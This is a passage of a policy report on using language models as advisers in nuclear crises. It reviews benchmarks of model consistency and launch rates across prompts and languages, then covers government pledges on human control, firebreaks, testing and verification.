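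The case for limited options depends on the difference between a few small weapons and a large attack, and the Pentagon is asking for more small weapons in its current nuclear review. If a model treats "nuclear" as a single category, it cannot help anyone decide whether an exchange would stay limited. Where the answers did differ, both models gave more nuclear answers after the sentence about a strategic strike than after the one about a smaller, supposedly more usable weapon, which is the opposite of what supporters of limited options would expect.

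But the test is poorly suited to this purpose. The answer options include only the threat and the use of nuclear force, so a model that favoured a tactical strike and rejected a strategic one could not show it. The strategic sentence also typically reports that "some decision makers are advocating" a strike, while the tactical one calls it a possible option, so the models may have responded to the advocates and not to the size of the weapon. The sentence about national survival never appears alone, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the strike. Payne's games suggest that models do distinguish tactical use from general war. A better test would offer strikes that differ in number, yield and target, and check whether the model ranks them differently as the situation changes.

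### What fixed options leave out

Multiple-choice questions make answers easy to compare, but they leave out options that real advisers have, such as proposing private messages, consultation with allies or waiting for more information. To see what was missing, Jensen and colleagues repeated 17 of the prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and in 14 of the 24 on arms control, where every alternative they proposed was to cooperate with conditions. At least one of two independent coders matched 28 of the 40 proposed alternatives to the option the same model usually chose. Of the other 12, eight favoured restraint or cooperation and four favoured more force. The fixed options therefore seem to distort the arms-control results most, and the 69 and 72 per cent refusal rates for Gemini and GLM may partly reflect the lack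 of an option to bargain.

The benchmark has no correct answers, because experts disagree about them. It also has no human baseline, so the results cannot be used to judge whether a model is less consistent than a group of officers answering the same question five times. Two people from similar professional backgrounds wrote all the scenarios, and every prompt is in English. One printed example appears to have its labels swapped, with a military operation marked "no intervention" and doing nothing marked "high intervention". Anyone relying on the results about stopping other states' nuclear programmes should first check whether the labels are also swapped in the released data.

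### When models answer in their own words

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) had already tested the consistency of advice given without a fixed list of options. Five models, four from OpenAI, advised the American president in a crisis with China near Taiwan, in which Chinese militia boats were harassing a damaged American destroyer. For each simulation, the study collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 possible pairs.

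The researchers compared the models' answers using software that scores how far two texts differ in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In trials on ordinary question-and-answer texts, swapping in synonyms scored 0.08 on average, rearranging the sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. The researchers treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some real difference. All five models' answers differed by more than synonyms or rearranged sentences would produce.

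The scores can be used to find answers worth comparing, but a person still has to read the answers, which are easier to interpret. In a pair that scored 0.72, one answer from GPT-4o mini recommended sending more ships to ensure "overwhelming force", and another recommended moving the task force further from the danger. The two memos would lead a president to do nearly opposite things. In a pair from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that scored 0.25, the answers gave almost the same advice, which was to express regret, propose talks and keep the ships where they were.

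Part of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each word a model writes. Shrivastava and colleagues used a temperature of 1, as did Jensen and colleagues. Lower settings made the answers more alike, though at 0.2 they still differed more than rephrasing would explain. Newer models can be much more consistent on simpler tasks. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports alphas of about 0.97 or higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash when they predicted survey answers ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. GPT-5.4-mini's alphas were only 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on another.

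A vendor could therefore make a model look more consistent by turning the temperature down, without making its answers any better founded. If two options are almost equally likely, the model will then output the same one every time, but rephrasing the question can change which one it is.

Shrivastava and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and reworded the prompt 20 times without changing its meaning. For most of the models they compared, the answers varied about as much as they had at a temperature of 0.2. Larger changes, such as a different crisis or a different role for the model, caused more variation than a temperature of 1 in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only about as much as a temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 in the other models. The paper's abstract says rewording can cause more inconsistency than temperature does, but the detailed results support this only for the larger changes, and different advice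 may be appropriate in a different crisis. The effect of pure rewording is smaller but more relevant to a command centre, where officers will phrase the same question differently.

### Asking in Japanese

Touchent gave models one final move against a defenceless opponent, mainly to test the effect of language. The first nine rounds were scripted, and Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in a board game because some models had refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. Each of the nine models faced three positions (losing, level and ahead) in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese, with 30 runs of each combination.

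| Model and position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ahead | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, level | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ahead | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, ahead | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

*Share of runs in which the model launched.*

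When their side was level or ahead, the three Claude models launched much less often in Japanese (5 of 180 runs) than in English (52 of 180). Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when its side was ahead. The other five models launched in most runs in every language.

Changing the language could make a model safer or more dangerous. Touchent's title emphasises the reassuring results, advising anyone who wants to avoid a nuclear recommendation to ask in Japanese. A safety test in English alone would have missed the increases in risk. Claude Opus never launched from a level position in English but did so in 30 per cent of the Portuguese runs, and Gemini's launch rate when ahead rose from 53 to 100 per cent in both French and Portuguese.

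A follow-up with Claude Sonnet separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. Each prompt included an instruction to write the analysis in either English or Japanese.

| Prompt | Analysis in English | Analysis in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of the analysis had the larger effect. Claude had translated the prompts, so a slanted translation might have explained the original result, but it cannot explain why the launch rate fell from 93 to 37 per cent when the model analysed the same English prompt in a different language. Telling the model to reason in English, an instruction most people would consider harmless, more than doubled the launch rate for that prompt, from 40 to 93 per cent.

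Japanese answers often mentioned civilian lives or moral consequences, although the prompt did not. Among the 30 English runs in which Sonnet was ahead, it launched in one of the 13 that used moral language and in 11 of the 17 that did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts link nuclear weapons more closely to their victims. This is plausible but untested. The model produces its reasons and its decision together, so the moral language may accompany restraint without causing it.

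Other studies disagree on how much language matters. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models chose to escalate in up to 6.4 per cent of answers to a border conflict presented in French, far more often than in the study's English scenarios. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), which asked models to take positions on disputes between countries, found that switching from English to French, Russian or Chinese rarely changed those positions. The effect probably depends on the model and the question, so a government has to measure it on the system it means to use.

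### A test procedure for a reviewer

Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends several of the practices below but warns that following them would not show that a model is ready to inform national-security decisions. The practices can still reveal reasons to reject a model.

1. **Decide in advance which changes may alter the advice.** Repeating, reordering or rewording a question should not, and neither should translating it. A different country or a shorter deadline may, but the vendor should predict the direction and give a reason before seeing the results.
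2. **Pin the version.** Record the exact model, its temperature and its other settings, and forbid silent updates in the contract. Touchent ran every test on a single day, 1 March 2026, and cautions that providers may change a model without notice. Closely related models can also differ. The national pattern that Fitoussi found in Claude Sonnet 5.5 was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and absent from Opus 5.5.
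3. **Repeat each question about 60 times.** Five runs have a 77 per cent chance of missing an answer that a model gives 5 per cent of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and 149 if the model gives it 2 per cent of the time. Report the worst answers as well as the average.
4. **Shuffle the options and count answers by their meaning.** On arms control, where there were two options, Llama picked the second one listed 65 per cent of the time. A vendor who always listed the cooperative option second would have made the model look more cooperative than it is.
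5. **Vary the state, then swap the sides.** Use the real names of the countries concerned, and ask for the opponent's best move as well as the user's own.
6. **Vary the language of both the prompt and the reasoning.** Include the languages of the intelligence reports that the system will read, and have people check the translations.
7. **Vary the deadline.** Give the same facts with no time limit, with a day to decide and with nine minutes.
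8. **Let the model answer freely.** Add "None of the above" to the fixed options, collect some answers in plain prose, and have people who do not know which model wrote them judge whether they recommend the same action.
9. **Test the whole configured system.** The instructions, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its filters can all change the advice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that the temperature setting and the wording of the prompt gave users "substantial leverage" over how escalatory the answers were. Results for the bare model therefore do not carry over to the product, and a change to any component means running the tests again. Twenty scenarios, each with two languages, two sides, two deadlines and 60 runs, come to 9,600 answers, about a fortieth of what Jensen and colleagues collected.

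## Making human control more than a formality

Governments have mostly answered worries about AI and nuclear weapons by promising that a human will stay in control. A leader could keep that promise while relying on an inconsistent language model, because the leader would still give the order. How much the promise protects anyone depends on its wording, which differs between governments.

### What governments have promised

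At a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 2022, the United States, Britain and France made one of the broadest promises, to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise from the order itself to the warnings and advice behind it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this and most of the other national statements. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) points out that the three countries' paper also mentions procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information and consider what to do, though it does not link them to AI.

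In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed more narrowly on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement does not cover the information behind that decision. It was still a step for China, which two months earlier had not joined the 60 countries endorsing a "blueprint for action" in Seoul that repeated the 2022 wording, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

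Russia reported in 2026 that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. It opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, as it correctly says, the phrase has no clear legal definition. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control, but India has not endorsed the Seoul blueprint. Pakistan has endorsed it and urges the other nuclear-armed states to accept the principle. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from North Korea or from Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, though this may mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine.

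On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and is not legally binding. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

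### Whether seven of the nine have accepted human control

The Arms Control Association counts seven nuclear-armed states that have endorsed human control in some form. The table sets their statements beside their votes.

| State | Strongest public statement | Does it cover informing the decision? | Vote in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing decisions | Yes | Against |
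| United Kingdom | Control and involvement in all critical actions | Yes | Against |
| France | Control and involvement in all critical actions | Yes | Against |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the Seoul blueprint | Yes | Abstained |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | Unclear | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision | No | Abstained |
| India | Decisions remain under human control | No | Abstained |
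| Israel | None listed | – | Against |
| North Korea | None listed | – | Against |

The claim about seven states is accurate if it means they have said publicly that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Only four have clearly extended this to the information behind the decision. None of the nine voted for the resolution. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have not yet formally committed to renouncing AI that launches nuclear weapons on its own.

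The votes do not show that these governments want machines to decide. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Russia wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan thought the text overlooked risks outside command systems and differences in how much states disclose.

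Governments can also drop nuclear weapons from their political promises. In February 2023 the State Department proposed a declaration on military AI that included the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons, according to a Washington Examiner report at the time, *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The published declaration no longer has that clause, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech by the Arms Control Association's director (Kimball, 2026). About sixty countries have endorsed the declaration, but that number doesn't measure support for the missing clause.

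### American law and policy

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the U.S. Congress's annual defence authorisation act, states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". An officer turning a launch key is one such action. The section does not require a human role in preparing advice for the president. It also lists uses of AI that Congress favours, including making communications and warning networks more secure and planning more efficient.

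*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a White House rule that covers advice. It prohibits agencies from using AI "intended" to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions. The rule would arguably allow a system intended to help officers, even if it left them with nothing to do but agree.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft banned the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft did not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The committee released the negotiated text on 8 December, but its announcement lists none of the provisions (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), so anyone citing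 the ban as law should first check that it survived the negotiations and that the act is in force.

Vendors' own restrictions are not a dependable substitute for law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon retaliated against it. Terms of service that keep a language model out of nuclear planning would probably come under the same pressure.

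### The case for AI support

US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, wants more AI. Its commander said in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". Richard Correll, the present commander, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", helping it interpret vast streams of data. Kimball quotes both statements with some alarm. Correll did not specify in his statement whether AI helps judge attacks or prepare strike options, and what he said is consistent with Scharre and Depp's finding that nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon.

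Advocates argue that sensors now produce more data than officers can read in the minutes available, and that sorting it with software gives the leader more time. They can add that refusing AI has risks too. Horowitz describes periods when a technology works better than people believe, and a government might then reject a filter that would have caught a false alarm. Horowitz also argues that leaders who see the risks clearly may become more cautious about where they let algorithms replace people.

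This case does not depend on a machine making the decision. The European Leadership Network (2025) finds that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty implicitly agree that people must make the final decision, but envisage several kinds of AI support. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, proposes five principles for policymakers. The first is that humans remain the most essential element of nuclear command.

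The argument is strongest for protecting communications and for filtering sensor data, where officers can compare the result with another sensor. It is much weaker for ranking strike options, because an officer in a crisis could not use a later measurement to check whether the option ranked second was better than the one ranked first.

### One briefing

Suppose that an aide wakes the head of a government during a severe crisis. The country has missile silos and well-hidden submarines. A screen shows the following:

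- **Assessment:** six missiles are heading for a naval base (91 per cent confidence).
- **Time left to decide:** six minutes.
- **Option 1 (recommended):** strike the launch site with four warheads.
- **Option 2:** strike the launch site and the regional command post.
- **Option 3:** strike all of the opponent's known missile silos.

The leader asks the duty officer, who is looking at the same screen, whether the attack is real. The officer thinks so. The leader rejects the second and third options as excessive, chooses the first and reads out the code, and the launch crews turn their keys.

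This would satisfy the Biden-Xi understanding, because a human made the decision, and Section 1638, because people carried out the order. It would probably also satisfy a lenient reading of the 2022 statement, because an officer took part in informing the leader.

But the software had left out a radar that should have detected the missiles by then but had not. To keep the screen simple, the designers had chosen to display only sensors that reported something. The 91 per cent figure comes from the earlier calculation for a single sensor in a severe crisis. If the silent radar is independent and equally good, the chance of an attack falls to 9 per cent.

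The six-minute deadline was also misleading, because it applied only to launching the missiles in the silos. The submarines could have retaliated hours later. On the earlier figures, the leader of a country with secure submarines should be about 99 per cent sure of an attack before launching, so even 91 per cent was too low. Nothing on the screen was false, but either omission alone was enough to turn the right decision into the wrong one.

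The menu also had no option to wait or to call the opponent. The leader could have asked for either, but would have had to think of it within six minutes of waking up.

Leaders have always depended on other people for their facts and options, and a human staff can mislead a president too. But a president can question several advisers and notice when they disagree. In this briefing, the officer's agreement added no evidence because it was based on the same screen. For human control to be real, the person in charge must have some way to discover that the machine is wrong and enough time to act.

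The promises also leave out non-nuclear attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or conventional strikes to try to stop missiles before they take off. A system might predict a launch and recommend bombing the launcher. A commander could approve this without using a nuclear weapon, so a promise about nuclear use might not apply. The opponent might see the bombing as the start of a disarming strike and fire its remaining missiles.

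### Barriers between the software and the weapons

For most countries, a ban on automated launch is the safeguard with the smallest drawbacks. It prevents a false alarm from starting a war with nobody able to stop it, and gives rivals one less reason to automate their own launches. It makes retaliation slightly less certain, but deterrence rarely needs that extra certainty. A government that fears losing its leaders can delegate launch authority to officers instead.

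Kimball wants to enforce the ban with "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. A barrier could also wrongly block a valid order, which is the old conflict between ensuring that weapons "always" work when ordered and "never" work otherwise. If an order had to pass three barriers, and each wrongly blocked one valid order in 1,000, about 0.3 per cent of valid orders would fail. That failure rate would hardly encourage an attacker, because a retaliation order would still have a 99.7 per cent chance of getting through.

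Kimball also proposes physically disconnecting early-warning AI from launch authority. An inspector could verify a physical separation more easily than a restriction written in software. But the separation would not have helped in the briefing, where a person read the output and acted on it. Kimball also proposes keeping AI out of nuclear targeting altogether, which would have required people to write the three options. That would also slow planning and give up the reduction in collateral damage that Congress hopes for. A compromise would be to allow such software in peacetime, when lawyers and planners can examine every option, and forbid it once an attack may be under way.

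The silent radar is an argument for a second safeguard, an independent warning channel that does not pass through AI. It guards against a single fault that makes every source appear to agree. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, has warned that using AI to merge data may give leaders "false confidence" in what they see. The channel needs its own sensors, because bypassing AI does not correct data from a faulty satellite. It also needs people who can still interpret the raw data. The Senate's draft act would have the Pentagon study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills", which should include this one. In a real attack, resolving a disagreement between the two channels could take more time than a government planning to launch on warning has.

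Separating nuclear from conventional command systems reduces the risk that a cyberattack will be misread. If one network serves both, an opponent that hacks it to stop a conventional air raid may appear to be disabling the nuclear deterrent. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) adds that AI could give technologically weaker states, including some without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt nuclear command. A shared network also makes it harder to tell which rules apply. According to SIPRI (2026), the United States promises "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over conventional force, and a program that serves both has to meet the stricter standard or be split in two.

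Separation is expensive because a country must pay for two sets of links, and it may weaken the nuclear side by removing spare routes for a launch order. It also conflicts with the Pentagon's plans to integrate the two systems more closely. An opponent would not necessarily know that the systems were separate, so the owner would have to explain at least part of the arrangement, and that would reveal which links matter most.

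### Testing before use

Testing a system before anyone relies on it can show whether it makes dangerous recommendations. American law has begun to require some testing. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 2026 defence act includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models. The Senate's draft for 2027 would add tests in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would do the work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

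The tests should cover the officials as well as the software. Testers could put deliberate errors, such as the missing radar, into exercise briefings and count how often officials notice them. Even if officials caught 20 out of 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, so one successful exercise would not show that they are reliable.

Every update needs a new round of testing, which delays useful improvements. RSIS also points out that there is little data and few benchmarks for nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in a crisis. Failure in a simulation is still a good reason not to buy the system.

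### More time and a way to ask

A rule that every briefing must include the option to wait would take very little effort to program. The screen would have to show what the country could still do after absorbing the attack, so the leader could see whether the deadline was real. Designers could defeat the rule by putting the option last or attaching a frightening casualty figure to it. A country with vulnerable forces has a harder problem, because an accurate display would show that it could lose most of its deterrent by waiting.

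The display therefore cannot replace a change in the forces. Kimball asks nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, and to agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. A government with well-hidden submarines could do this at little risk, but one without them would first have to buy better submarines or mobile missiles to do so safely.

However, SIPRI warns that a state which fears AI-assisted tracking of its weapons may adopt launch on warning to protect its deterrent. And if AI software cuts the assessment of an attack from six minutes to two, the military could use the four minutes saved to convene the conference later or add more analysis, instead of giving the leader more time to decide.

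Communication links let governments use extra time to ask each other what has happened. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, is developing CATALINK, a link meant to keep working in a crisis. Horowitz proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Under his proposal, militaries would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy.

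The usual objection is that an attacker would lie, and a bare denial is weak evidence because guilty and innocent governments would both deny an attack. An admission is more useful because the other side can check it. If a government reports that it has fired one missile by accident and says where it will land, the other side can track the missile's path and see whether more follow. An attacker could send the same message to delay retaliation, but a country with a secure second strike can wait and still retaliate.

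### Verification and the fear of falling behind

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot tell from those images whether a program ranks strike options. A government could show inspectors a button for human approval, then bypass it in wartime with a small software change. To check for this, inspectors would need access to a state's most secret systems, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to grant.

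The Arms Control Association suggests starting with smaller steps. Military officials would report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, independent auditors would check whether they followed good practice, and states would hold technical talks on firebreaks. In Kimball's version, the reports would go to a standing group of government experts. Reports can be false, but they give other governments specific statements to question. Kimball also proposes a freeze on strategic launchers, which would be much easier to verify. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 launchers, China has about 550 including empty silos, and Britain and France have about 96 together. A freeze would ease the fear of a first strike that makes risky software attractive, but it would not control the software itself.

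Perry World House is looking for agreements that both Washington and Beijing might accept, and thinks AI in nuclear forces may be a more promising subject than most. It argues that rules made now would stay relevant for years despite the speed of AI development, because militaries absorb new technology slowly. It also argues that AI's commercial origins help, because governments can refer to testing standards that are already partly public. The argument about slow adoption is weaker now that Strategic Command calls AI integral to its mission, but adopting a data tool is still much quicker than rebuilding a nuclear command system.

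IST contributes here mostly through education. *Two Black Boxes* (Murphy, 2026) calls for a shared understanding between AI developers and nuclear policymakers, and IST runs a programme that gives mid-career security officials practical experience with AI. That experience would need some depth, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew only a little about AI relied on it too much.

Fear of falling behind may be harder to overcome than the technical problems. President Donald Trump has called for the United States to win a "race" for dominance in AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in 2025 the American delegation to the UN opposed a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime". Officials who think this way may see any limit on their own systems as helping China.

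The fear is reasonable for some uses of AI. A rival that used AI to track submarines could threaten a country's ability to retaliate, and the country would have to respond. The fear is much less reasonable for decision support. If both sides have secure submarines, a rival that chooses its strike options five minutes sooner will still suffer the same retaliation.

Several of these safeguards also benefit the country that adopts them whatever its rival does, so it has reason to adopt them without an agreement or proof of what the other side is doing. A ban on automated launch, an independent warning channel, honest testing and an option to wait all protect a government from starting a war by mistake. A longer decision time does the same for a country with secure submarines. The crisis link and the freeze on launchers require the rival to take part.
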